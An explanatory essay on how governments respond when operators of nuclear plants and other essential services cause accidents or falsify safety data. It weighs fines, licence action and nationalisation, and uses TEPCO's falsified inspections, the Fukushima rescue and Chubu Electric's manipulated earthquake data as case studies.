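# State takeover or fines after serious safety failures: nuclear power, rail, utilities, aviation, banking and AI

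## What a government can do after a safety failure, and what the choice depends on

Governments let companies run nuclear plants, railways, water and electricity networks, oil rigs, aircraft factories and banks on condition that they run them safely. When an operator causes a serious accident, or its safety data turn out to be false, the government has to decide what to do with the operator. The options range from leaving it alone to taking it into public ownership. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the United States fined BP and left the company with its shareholders. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Japanese state took a majority of the votes in the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

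The measures differ in what they change: the operator's cash, its permission to operate, its management or its ownership.

| Measure | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The operator pays money to the state as punishment | Cash |
| Licence action | A regulator suspends, limits or withdraws permission to operate | Permission |
| Regulatory forbearance | A regulator drops or delays a sanction or requirement that the rules allow or demand | Nothing at once |
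| Restructuring | The operator gets new owners, debts, managers or divisions while it goes on operating | Management, ownership or debts, in any mixture |
| Receivership | A court or regulator appoints a person to control the company in place of its board | Management |
| Special administration | A British court puts an essential company under an administrator whose first duty is to keep the service running | Management |
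| Nationalisation | The state acquires the company, or a majority of its votes | Ownership, and with it the power to replace management |

"State takeover" covers special administration, nationalisation and any receivership that the government initiates. Receivership and special administration leave the shares with their holders, at least at first. Nationalisation transfers the shares, but the same engineers may keep running the plant. A fine is distinct from compensation, which goes to victims, although both come out of the same assets. Forbearance has no visible immediate effect, and any harm comes later, if the operator and its competitors learn to expect leniency.

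Governments often combine measures. In a deferred prosecution agreement, for example, prosecutors file a criminal charge but suspend it while the company pays and meets conditions, which may include changes to how it manages safety.

### How large a fine has to be

Economists treat a penalty roughly as a price. A firm that compares gains with costs weighs the expected penalty, which is the sum it would have to pay multiplied by q, the probability that the state detects and punishes the act. For the expected penalty to equal the harm the act causes, H, the sum has to be H/q. The firm then goes ahead only if it gains more from the act than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) with first stating the enforcement problem in formal economic terms.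 Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker wanted to minimise society's total loss, including the cost of fighting crime, rather than prevent every offence.

Suppose a firm causes $10 billion of harm and has a 0.5 probability of being punished. The penalty under the rule is $20 billion. If the firm is worth $8 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected penalty is $4 billion, compared with $10 billion of harm. Better investigators would narrow the gap, but even if punishment were certain, the firm would lose only $8 billion.

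An operator is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it can cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it would not build if it had to bear the full expected losses, and it may then spend too little on safety.

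The second distortion is easier to see with a risk than with a certain harm. Suppose the $8 billion firm can buy a $50 million safety system that lowers the chance of the $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The system is worth its price because it reduces expected harm by $100 million. But it reduces the firm's expected penalty by only $40 million, from $80 million to $40 million, so the firm does not buy it.

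Shavell also found a partial solution. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes the accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. If due care means having the safety system, a firm that buys it avoids the whole $80 million, which makes the purchase worthwhile. On these numbers, a firm must be worth more than $10 billion to buy the system under strict liability, but only more than $5 billion under negligence. Below $5 billion, neither rule gives it enough reason to buy. Shavell proves more generally that under either rule, a firm with low enough assets takes too little care, and with still lower assets takes none.

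The negligence rule is harder to apply, because the authorities have to find out whether the firm took due care. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from a chimney's exhaust. An inspector can easily verify that a factory has installed one but may be unable to verify how well the factory cleans it. They also show that mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence, since clearing guilty firms reduces the expected fine for a violation and punishing compliant firms leaves them with less to gain from complying. If inquiries wrongly clear 20% of guilty firms and wrongly condemn 10% of innocent ones, the deterrent effect of a fine falls by 30%.

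A government has to put Shavell's other remedies in place before an accident. If it has used none of them, it can reach only what the operator owns afterwards. Compulsory liability insurance makes the operator pay for expected harm through its premiums. But if the insurer cannot observe staff training, a utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy may train its staff less well than an uninsured one would. A minimum level of assets keeps out the poorest operators, along with some that could have paid for the harm they were likely to do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) returns to both remedies and their drawbacks. The law can also make a parent company liable for its subsidiary, regulate safety directly, or threaten individuals with prison.

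### The deterrence trap, and fines paid in shares

John Coffee, an American law professor, also found that a firm's assets limit what a fine can deter. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981) calculates the penalty from what the firm gains by breaking the law, whereas Polinsky and Shavell calculate it from the harm. To deter, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of punishment. If the $8 billion firm could save $500 million by hiding a defect and ran a 5% risk of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion, which is more than the firm has. Coffee calls this the deterrence trap. He thought it common because companies can conceal most corporate offences and because safety violations often depend on judgments that the participants can rationalise. The exception he discusses is price-fixing, which is harder to conceal because it needs many conspirators.

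Because a firm may gain far less from a violation than the harm it could cause, a fine the firm can afford may be enough to deter it. If a firm saves $50 million by leaving out a safety system, and inspectors have an even chance of noticing, any fine above $100 million makes the omission unprofitable on average. The $8 billion firm can pay that easily. The fine can be this small because the state imposes it for the omission, whether or not an accident follows. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) shows that "punishment equal to damage" and "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the right punishment may be higher or lower than the damage done. For an operator too poor to pay for a disaster, a fine for the violation is therefore more promising than a fine based on the harm, provided that inspectors have something like an even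 chance of finding the violation.

Coffee had two further doubts about cash fines. The first is that they hurt people other than those responsible. A large fine lowers the value of the company's shares and bonds, may lead to layoffs, and may raise prices for customers where competition is weak. Judges know this and are reluctant to impose large fines. The second is that fining the company may not deter the manager who decides whether to break the law. Coffee imagines a middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal if he misses a profit target and a 40% chance that the authorities catch the company if he meets it by breaking the law. He might take that risk even though the company would not want him to, because its conviction would hurt him less than losing his job.

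Coffee's remedy is the equity fine, which the company pays in newly issued shares. Suppose the $8 billion firm has 80 million shares at $100 each, and a court orders it to issue 20 million more to a public fund for victims of crime. The company's assets and debts are unchanged, so each of the 100 million shares is now worth about $80, and the fund's 20% stake is worth about $1.6 billion. The old shareholders have lost that amount, and the company has paid no cash. Coffee would have courts value the new shares at their price before the indictment, which would make this nominally a $2 billion fine. Managers lose too, because many of them hold stock options, and because a large block of shares for sale invites a hostile bidder who might replace them. California's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), later paid wildfire victims partly in its own shares, though as compensation rather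 than as a fine.

The equity fine solves the shortage of cash, but it is still limited by what the company is worth. The new shares cannot be worth more than the whole company, so a company worth $8 billion still cannot cover $20 billion. After a disaster the company may be worth far less. If its value has dropped to $2 billion, a 20% stake brings in $400 million. If the new shares carry more than half the votes and the state keeps them, it has nationalised the company. Coffee avoids this by having the fund sell its holding. His case for the equity fine is theoretical, and he expected some courts to think it unfair to shareholders.

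In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) judged that corporate criminal liability in the United States "largely fails" as a deterrent. He pointed to deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements, and generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that had not worked. A fine can therefore be too small to deter even when the operator could pay much more.

### The case for taking over, and the case against

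Shavell's result about poor operators gives one reason for takeover. A company that has caused a ruinous accident may owe more than it owns. Its shareholders then have almost nothing left to lose, so further fines give them no reason to be careful with what the company still operates. A government can still replace the people in charge, however little money the company has left.

A second reason applies to solvent companies as well. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. In the paper's model, the provider can put effort into improving quality or cutting costs, and no contract can specify every aspect of quality. A private provider has a stronger incentive than a government employee to do both, because it keeps more of the benefit. It cuts costs too far because it ignores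 the damage to the parts of quality that the contract leaves out. The paper applies the model to private prisons. Much of safety is also hard to specify in a contract or licence, which can require a monthly inspection but can hardly specify how carefully the inspector looks.

The model also gives a reason against takeover, because public employees have less incentive to improve anything as well as less incentive to cut corners. The argument for public operation is much weaker if the state can specify what it wants and check that it gets it.

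The main argument against takeover comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who studied socialist economies. He described a soft budget constraint, in which an organisation that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to avoid them. In a passage included in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Gérard Roland says that state-owned enterprises that made losses would never shut down. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials prefer to keep a failing state company afloat and hope for a recovery, because privatising it means recognising the loss and so admitting that they supervised it badly. Guriev's argument concerns money, but an official in that position might be just as slow to publish a safety failure.

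Private companies can also have soft budget constraints. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) treats the problem as a feature of market economies as well as socialist ones. A private water company or a large bank may expect a rescue because the government cannot let the service stop. Nationalising such a company may only make explicit a guarantee that its managers already counted on. The stronger objection to takeover therefore applies where the operator could have gone bankrupt and that prospect was keeping it careful.

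### Severe sanctions and mild ones

Governments rarely begin with a takeover, and one school of thought holds that firms comply mainly because a takeover is possible. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite set out the idea in 1990 in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. He argues that regulators can rely on persuasion when they have severe penalties available, as long as they also have a range of milder ones. He calls such a regulator a "Benign Big Gun". Ayres and Braithwaite used the phrase as a chapter title in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the book from which many regulators took the image of an enforcement pyramid.

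A regulator that follows the idea starts with advice or a warning. If the operator resists, the regulator moves up to fines and then to licence action, and if the operator complies, it moves back down. An operator that can see the penalties at the top of the pyramid has a reason to comply early, so the regulator seldom has to escalate. An escalation ladder is a published set of these steps, with the conditions for moving up and down. Polinsky and Shavell give a separate reason for having many steps, which they call marginal deterrence. If forging an inspection record brought the same penalty as concealing an accident, an operator that had already forged the record would face no further penalty for concealing the accident.

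The top step is the weak point. In its criteria for inspection and enforcement, the OECD asks for sanctions strong enough to outweigh the profit from a violation and flexible enough that officials will credibly use them. Its example of a very severe sanction is closing an establishment. If the $8 billion firm supplied a city's electricity, its managers might put the chance of losing its licence at 1%, because the city would lose power. Losing the licence would cost the firm all $8 billion, so the expected loss would be $80 million, and a $200 million fine that the regulator is sure to impose would deter them more.

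The enforcement pyramid has a mixed record in practice. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) describes gradual escalation as difficult in many respects, and attributes part of the pyramid's popularity to its support for the professional autonomy that regulators want. John Braithwaite's page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. But Braithwaite is a proponent who selected these studies himself, and evidence about corporate crime in general may not apply well to a sole supplier of water or power.

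A government can make the threat of its most severe sanction more believable by taking the decision away from officials who may lose their nerve, as American banking law does by tying takeover to a bank's capital ratio. It can also design a severe sanction that does not interrupt the service. Under special administration, for example, a rail company's managers lose control but the trains keep running, so the threat is believable even if the government is unwilling to stop train services.

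### Five questions

The theory leaves the choice of measure to the facts of each case, and five of those facts matter most.

1. Can the operator pay? The answer can change overnight, because the accident itself destroys part of the operator's value. It also depends on who else has a claim. When assets fall short of the harm, each dollar of a fine is a dollar that victims do not receive.

2. Must the service continue? A regulator can ground one airline among several and passengers will rebook. It cannot close a city's only waterworks, and where that is so, withdrawing the licence means little unless someone else takes over the same day.

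3. Can anyone else run it? A forced sale needs a buyer, and a new operator needs qualified staff. If the only people who understand the plant already work there, even nationalisation replaces little more than the board, and it may fail if they leave.

4. Can the regulator learn the truth? Every measure except forbearance depends on this. False data lower the probability of punishment, defeat a negligence rule and leave a regulator on the wrong step of its ladder. That is a reason to punish falsification severely even when no accident has followed.

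5. Can the harm be compensated afterwards? Shavell's remedies for victims are compulsory insurance, on their side or the operator's, and public funds, all of which assume that money can make good the loss. It can for a burnt warehouse. For deaths, or for land that nobody can live on for decades, a penalty after the event does much less, and the case grows for measures that a government can take on the strength of a near miss or a forged record: tighter licence conditions, a suspension, or new management.

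## TEPCO: leniency in 2002, an accident in 2011, a state majority in 2012

In August 2002 Japan's nuclear regulator announced 29 cases in which TEPCO, which supplies electricity to Tokyo and the surrounding region, might have falsified its inspection records. The regulator had received the first allegations two years earlier. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. In 2012 the state took a majority of the company's voting rights. Most of the evidence that leniency in 2002 led to the accident is indirect.

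### What TEPCO falsified

TEPCO accepted that it had acted improperly in 16 of the 29 cases, which it listed in *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*. Most involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that surrounds the reactor core and guides the cooling water. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, inspections in 1993, 1995 and 1996 found cracks that were recorded in the English version of the inspection report but not the Japanese one. TEPCO did not tell the ministry about them. In the same reactor, staff clamped a cracked pipe meant to spray cooling water over the core in an emergency, and painted the clamps black to hide them.

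The ministry had an early chance to find out in 1998, when it received an anonymous tip about cracks in Unit 2 and sent inspectors. TEPCO had the descriptions of the cracks deleted from the report before the inspectors read it. When they inspected the old shroud, which TEPCO was replacing, a metal plate at the base of its stand hid the cracks.

The most serious falsification came to light only after the August announcement. It concerned the containment, the sealed vessel meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. In 1991 and 1992, Unit 1's containment was leaking about 2% of its contents a day, well above the 0.45% limit, according to Modern Power Systems. Staff pumped in air during the official test, with government inspectors present, and lowered the reading to 0.12%. Five outside lawyers whom TEPCO hired confirmed the deception, as the company acknowledged in its *Final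 report concerning the problem of leak tests* (2002).

### Two years from tip to announcement

The tip that exposed TEPCO came from an employee of a General Electric (GE) subsidiary that inspected its reactors. He wrote to the regulator on 3 July 2000 and gave his name and address. The regulator was then part of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The next day the ministry telephoned TEPCO and asked it to check. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* shows that the company replied in writing a day later and letters and meetings continued for about two years. An inspection at Fukushima in September 2000 found nothing.

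In December 2000 the regulator sent TEPCO papers that carried the informant's name and signature, according to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). This broke the government's policy on protecting informants. The regulator reportedly did not ask GE, a contractor, about the allegations until November 2001, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. It had spent more than a year questioning TEPCO, while GE had copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed. In May 2002 GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases.

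The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which had taken over regulation in 2001, published the 29 cases on 29 August 2002 and judged that they had no serious direct effect on safety. The day before, TEPCO had submitted an analysis that found no safety problem with the equipment still in use. But two weeks later, NISA's preliminary findings were that six cases might have breached technical requirements, five involved neglected or falsified inspection results and four showed a poor attitude to safety. It found nothing wrong in the other 14.

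TEPCO's chairman, president and head of nuclear power announced their resignations on 2 September, along with two senior advisers. The company presented the resignations as taking responsibility, and no regulator had ordered them. In October, NISA moved to shut down Unit 1 for a year over the leak tests, the first administrative penalty in the case. A Japan Times report of 26 October 2002, *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*, called this the longest suspension of a commercial reactor and the most severe penalty short of cancelling a licence. NISA treated the leak tests as worse than the hidden cracks because TEPCO had rigged an official inspection of a critical safety barrier.

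NISA did not cancel any licence, and it filed no criminal complaint over the leak tests because a three-year time limit had expired. An operator could therefore escape prosecution for such a falsification by hiding it for three years, however serious the offence. NS Energy reported that TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others over the tests, but did not punish any directors.

The scandal still led TEPCO to shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspections by 15 April 2003, and the company warned that Tokyo might run short of power, as VOA reported in *Japan May Face Power Shortage* (2003). Nuke Info Tokyo, an anti-nuclear newsletter, reported in *All 17 of TEPCO’s units shut down* that there had been no blackouts by 7 May, when TEPCO restarted one reactor. Tokyo's electricity use does not peak in spring, but the regulator still plainly had more room to suspend reactors than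 it had used. It had been lenient during the two years of quiet correspondence and in its treatment of the hidden cracks. Once the scandal was public, a year's suspension and 17 idle reactors were substantial consequences, though only the suspension was a punishment.

### Whether leniency contributed to the accident

A review of TEPCO's past data after the 2002 scandal found more falsification, including a faked test at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 1992, after an emergency cooling pump had failed during a government inspection. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that the company would probably escape punishment because the three-year limit had again expired. Ten days before the 2011 earthquake, TEPCO admitted that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks* adds that nobody had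 examined one power board for 11 years and that inspectors had faked records to make cursory checks look thorough. The 2002 penalties did not stop poor inspection, but neither the faked pump test nor the missed checks explain why a tsunami could disable the plant.

*TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, uses court records to reconstruct the separate history of that failure. In July 2002 a government research body warned that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake could occur off Fukushima. In 2006 the government revised its seismic guidelines, and NISA asked every utility to check its plants against them. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they had to use the 2002 warning, and in spring 2008 a calculation based on it gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, while the plant stood at 10 metres. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear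 division, decided to keep the existing assumption while the Japan Society of Civil Engineers studied the matter. One of the engineers later testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 the engineers asked for a joint team to plan countermeasures, but their colleagues refused, partly because nobody had settled how high the water might come.

The official inquiries blamed the regulator, NISA, as well as TEPCO. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *A manmade accident*. According to Scientific American, the commission also found that both knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines, and that the regulators left the timing to TEPCO. This leniency was much more closely connected to the accident than anything that happened in 2002.

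TEPCO itself drew the most direct connection between the two episodes. In a reform plan of March 2013, it admitted that it had blamed the earlier scandals on poor communication and problem-solving rather than a declining safety culture, and that its remedies had been inadequate as a result. But a harsher regulator might not have changed how the company understood the scandals. The 2002 resignations replaced individuals with others from the same background. Tsunehisa Katsumata, who became president after them, was chairman when the tsunami came. Okuyama notes that every TEPCO president from 1971 to 2008 had risen through one of two departments, which handled relations with politicians and with the bureaucracy.

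The claim that tougher treatment in 2002 would have led TEPCO to build a sea wall after 2008 is an inference. A heavy fine for false records would have discouraged falsification, but Muto's decision did not depend on falsifying anything. It is more plausible that tougher treatment would have helped by changing how the regulator worked. If NISA had learned in 2002 to check TEPCO's claims independently, it might have asked for the tsunami calculation and set a deadline for acting on it.

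### How the state took control

Japan's 1961 compensation law makes a nuclear plant's operator liable without limit and without proof of fault. Nobody else is liable, not even the reactor's manufacturer. The operator must carry insurance or an equivalent, and Article 16 allows the government to help if the damage exceeds that cover. The law exempts the operator if an extraordinary natural catastrophe caused the damage, and TEPCO at first claimed this exemption. The government and many legal scholars disagreed, because similar tsunamis had struck the region before. TEPCO then dropped the argument in its lawsuits with victims, as Morita recounts in *Rescuing Victims and Rescuing TEPCO* (2012).

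In March 2011 TEPCO had book assets of ¥14.8 trillion and equity of ¥1.6 trillion. Morita estimated the damage at more than ¥10 trillion, so as soon as the accident happened the company was judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages.

The government acted in two steps. First, in August 2011, the Diet passed a law that set up a state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives bonds to the NDF, the NDF turns them into cash for TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the victims. TEPCO is supposed to repay the money over time through annual contributions. Every other company with nuclear plants must also contribute. The law describes this as mutual insurance, but Morita points out that the premiums began after the accident, so the other companies were sharing a loss they had not caused. Their share prices fell.

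TEPCO records the aid as extraordinary profit without a matching debt, which kept it solvent on paper. But it still needed capital to stay in business. In July 2012 the NDF paid ¥1 trillion for new shares that carried just over half the votes, and it could convert some of them to increase its majority. This nationalised TEPCO, although the company remained listed and still had private shareholders.

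Those shareholders lost much of their influence and most of the value of their shares, but a bankruptcy would have wiped them out. Bondholders did better, since TEPCO kept paying them in full. The government asked the banks to write off part of their loans, but the banks resisted and kept their claims. They had bargaining power because TEPCO needed new loans from them to keep operating.

### The case for bankruptcy

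Hatsuru Morita, a Japanese law professor, argued before the share purchase that TEPCO should have gone through bankruptcy. Under Japanese law, staff pensions rank above power company bonds, and bonds rank above ordinary unsecured claims, including those of the accident's victims and the banks. He reasoned that if the state gave TEPCO enough money to pay the victims, the state would also have to cover everyone who ranked above or beside them.

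The balance sheet Morita gives can be used to estimate this cost. If the damage were exactly ¥10 trillion and the assets sold for their book value, ¥10 trillion would remain after pensions and bonds were paid. Unsecured claims would total ¥18.3 trillion, so banks and victims would each recover about 55% of what they were owed.

| ¥ trillion | Owed | Paid in bankruptcy | Paid after a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
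| Staff pensions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bondholders | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Banks and other unsecured creditors | 8.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Victims, before any separate state aid | 10.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| State money needed to pay victims in full | | 4.5 | 8.3 |

On these figures, the rescue uses ¥3.8 trillion more public money than topping up the victims' compensation directly, and the difference goes to the banks and other unsecured creditors. Morita proposed a separate fund to guarantee the victims' claims. A court would then split TEPCO into one company that kept the old liabilities and another that kept supplying electricity. Shareholders and lenders would bear losses because they, unlike the victims, could have monitored how TEPCO ran its plants. If the state always rescues them, they have no reason to do so, which is the soft budget constraint Kornai described.

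One objection to bankruptcy was that the power might fail. Morita answered that Japan Airlines and United Airlines both kept flying through bankruptcy, and that TEPCO could also keep operating if it paid its suppliers and staff. Another objection was that lower wages would drive away good employees, but public anger was likely to force wage cuts under the rescue too. Banks and institutional investors warned that a TEPCO default would frighten buyers of every power company's bonds and make it hard for other utilities to borrow. Morita thought this was exaggerated, since TEPCO had the oldest reactors and unusually bad management. He also thought a smaller bond market would be welcome if the market had depended on the expectation of rescue.

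His reply on the bond market is the least convincing. In 2011 Japan was losing much of its nuclear output and other utilities still had to finance their operations, so it was a bad time to test investors' reaction. Morita attributes the government's choice mostly to lobbying by banks and by TEPCO, whose employees had influence through the trade unions that supported the governing party. The Finance Ministry opposed outright nationalisation because the state might then have to take on the damaged reactors and the compensation itself.

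The table's comparison also leaves out repayment. TEPCO is meant to repay the aid, whereas under Morita's scheme the reorganised company would owe the victims almost nothing further and taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The rescue costs the state less only if TEPCO earns enough over several decades to repay the aid.

### What the rescue has cost so far

According to Okuyama, TEPCO had paid ¥9.54 trillion in compensation by July 2020 and had received ¥9.38 trillion from the NDF, so state-backed money had covered about 98% of the compensation. The government's estimate of the accident's total cost, including decommissioning and decontamination, rose from ¥21.5 trillion in 2016 to ¥23.4 trillion in 2023.

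TEPCO's latest business plan, which ministers approved on 26 January 2026, commits it to ¥200 billion a year for compensation and ¥300 billion a year for decommissioning. At that rate TEPCO would need 47 years to pay ¥23.4 trillion, though other utilities also contribute and the state hopes to recover decontamination costs by selling its TEPCO shares. Preparing to remove the melted fuel is expected to take another 12 to 15 years, and TEPCO recorded a ¥903 billion loss for this work. The company concedes in its *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026) that its finances are not solid enough to support both the clean-up and its ordinary business, even if it restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

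Under the plan, TEPCO is inviting proposals from outside investors who would bring money, technology and staff, and it is flexible about how large a stake they take in its businesses. But partners must help to fund the work at Fukushima, and they may withdraw only in a way that is consistent with full repayment of the public money. TEPCO's profits are also largely committed to the costs of the 2011 accident.

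The state has not begun to withdraw from TEPCO, although ministers spoke of "temporary" nationalisation in early 2012. Under the 2026 plan, the NDF will keep more than half the votes and continue to send its officials to work at the company. It will review its role as the clean-up and the search for partners progress. If reform stalls, it may convert its remaining special shares into ordinary ones, which would increase its control.

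### Safety under state control

The change of control had one early benefit, a franker account of the accident from TEPCO. In June 2012, under the old management, the company had published an investigation that concluded that its staff could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Takafumi Anegawa, a nuclear engineer at TEPCO, thought the company could never run a reactor again if that was all the remorse it showed, and he began work on the franker account. Other departments objected that it would betray former executives who might face lawsuits, but the new management adopted it as the reform plan of March 2013. In that plan, TEPCO accepted that its safety culture had declined without anybody noticing.

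However, it did not describe how managers had put off the tsunami work in 2008 and 2009. In 2017, five years after the state took its majority, TEPCO was still arguing in court that its measures before the accident had been appropriate. Kazuhiko Toyama, an outside director from 2017 to 2020, told Okuyama that the company had "a fierce inertia for maintaining the status quo". Okuyama also found that TEPCO tended to follow the letter of the new safety rules. It kept 42 fire engines at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, parked together in two areas. An executive told him that the number was irrational, but that the company had gone along with the regulator because the engines were cheap.

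TEPCO's worst failures under state control also took place at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan coast. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. Inspectors then learned that intruder detection equipment had been out of order at several points and that TEPCO had not provided adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented the plant from operating. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023 after further inspections. TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026, its first reactor restart since the accident, but stopped it about a day later when an alarm sounded as operators were withdrawing control rods. It restarted the reactor in February.

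State ownership did not prevent basic security lapses at TEPCO or protect the company from its regulator. That regulator, the NRA, had replaced NISA in 2012, and the government placed it under the environment ministry instead of the ministry that promotes nuclear power, as Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama explain in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020). The NRA's ban lasted more than two and a half years and covered a whole plant, compared with one year and one reactor in 2002. The NRA has also been quicker to follow up informants' reports. When an informant accused Chubu Electric of fabricating seismic data, the NRA investigated and then suspended its review of the reactors concerned, according to Newsday.

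TEPCO's regulator and owner both changed in 2012, so its record cannot show how much either change contributed. Comparisons of many public and private operators are better evidence on ownership. The record does show that the state has a conflict of interest. TEPCO estimates that one working reactor adds about ¥100 billion a year to its income, and the state needs that income to get its money back. The government is therefore relying on the NRA to keep reactors shut when necessary, even though this costs the government money.

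### The trials

In June 2012 more than 1,300 residents of Fukushima filed a criminal complaint against 33 TEPCO executives and government officials. Prosecutors declined to charge any of the executives because they saw little chance of conviction. In Japan, panels of 11 randomly chosen citizens can review such decisions, and two panels overruled the prosecutors. Katsumata, Muto and a former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, went on trial for criminal negligence.

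The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019 for lack of evidence. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of the other two in March 2025. Johnson and his co-authors argue that the prosecution was still worthwhile because it revealed much that TEPCO had concealed or denied. The engineers' testimony about 2008 is the best example. Prosecutors had known the details since 2013 but had not released them, and the earlier inquiries had not described them.

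Shareholders who sued former directors on TEPCO's behalf had more success for a time. Any damages would go to the company. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay ¥13.3 trillion. The court held that the government's 2002 earthquake warning was reliable enough to require action, and that watertight doors might have prevented the disaster. No individual could have paid more than a tiny fraction of that sum, so a far smaller award would have deterred directors just as much.

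The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025, finding that the directors could not have been expected to foresee the danger on the evidence they had. TEPCO itself never sued its former managers, before or after the state took control, and did not ask them to give up any of their property. Japan had been much harder on its bankers. By Okuyama's count, the authorities arrested 134 current and former executives and employees of failed or troubled financial institutions between 1995 and 2003, and 15 of them went to prison.

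## Falsified safety data without an accident: Chubu Electric and Davis-Besse

TEPCO's false records came to light nine years before its accident, so it is hard to judge the penalties for lying separately from what came later. In two other cases, a nuclear operator misled its regulator and no accident followed. Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant from about 2012. The utility FirstEnergy gave false assurances in 2001 about its Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where acid had almost eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel.

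### How Chubu manipulated the earthquake data

Hamaoka stands on the coast about 200 km west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request. It asked the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2014 to review Unit 4 for a restart, and in 2015 to review Unit 3. An applicant has to show that its reactors can withstand the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking it should expect at the site. The higher that figure, the more the operator has to strengthen the plant.

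Engineers can calculate the shaking by treating the fault as a surface and simulating how it ruptures, as the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center explains in an article on the origins of the fraud. The simulations vary at random, so one assumed earthquake can produce many different ground motions. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 for each assessment and taken the one closest to their average as the "representative wave".

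In fact, Chubu's staff manipulated the selection in two ways. Sometimes they generated many sets of motions, each with its own average, and submitted the set they liked best. Other times they picked the representative wave first and then found 19 others that put it in the middle, as Xinhua described in *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). In March 2026 Chubu admitted to using the first method at least 105 times and the second at least three times, according to a Kyodo report in Japan Today. The company had asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

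Suppose the simulated peaks range from 800 to 1,200 units and average 1,000. A set of 20 chosen without bias will usually average near 1,000. If an engineer picks a wave that peaks at 850 and adds 19 others between 800 and 900, the chosen wave is still the closest to the average of its set, but the plant has to withstand 15% less shaking. A reviewer who did not know how many other curves Chubu had discarded would see nothing wrong with these 20.

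A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of 225 assessments involved improper practices. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. It is still unclear how far Chubu understated the shaking. In its *Summary of the Report* (2026), the company said in March that it had been unable to confirm the effect on the waves it chose. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, cited a reported reduction of 10–20% in parliament in November. According to a December report in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, an opposition member objected that this figure came from a single case and was neither the average nor the maximum.

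### Internal warnings and an outside tip

Chubu employees began reporting the manipulation internally in 2018, and senior managers dismissed warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). One report reached Satoru Katsuno while he was president. The company disregarded an outside lawyer's opinion on the report and accepted the view of the civil engineering department, which was doing the falsifying, Shimbun Akahata reported when Chubu withdrew its applications.

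The NRA also missed the fraud when it broadly accepted Chubu's ground-motion estimate in 2023. It learned of the fraud only in February 2025, through a tip from outside the company. After NRA officials began interviewing Chubu that May, the company collected and rewrote data behind 69 of the 225 assessments. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up.

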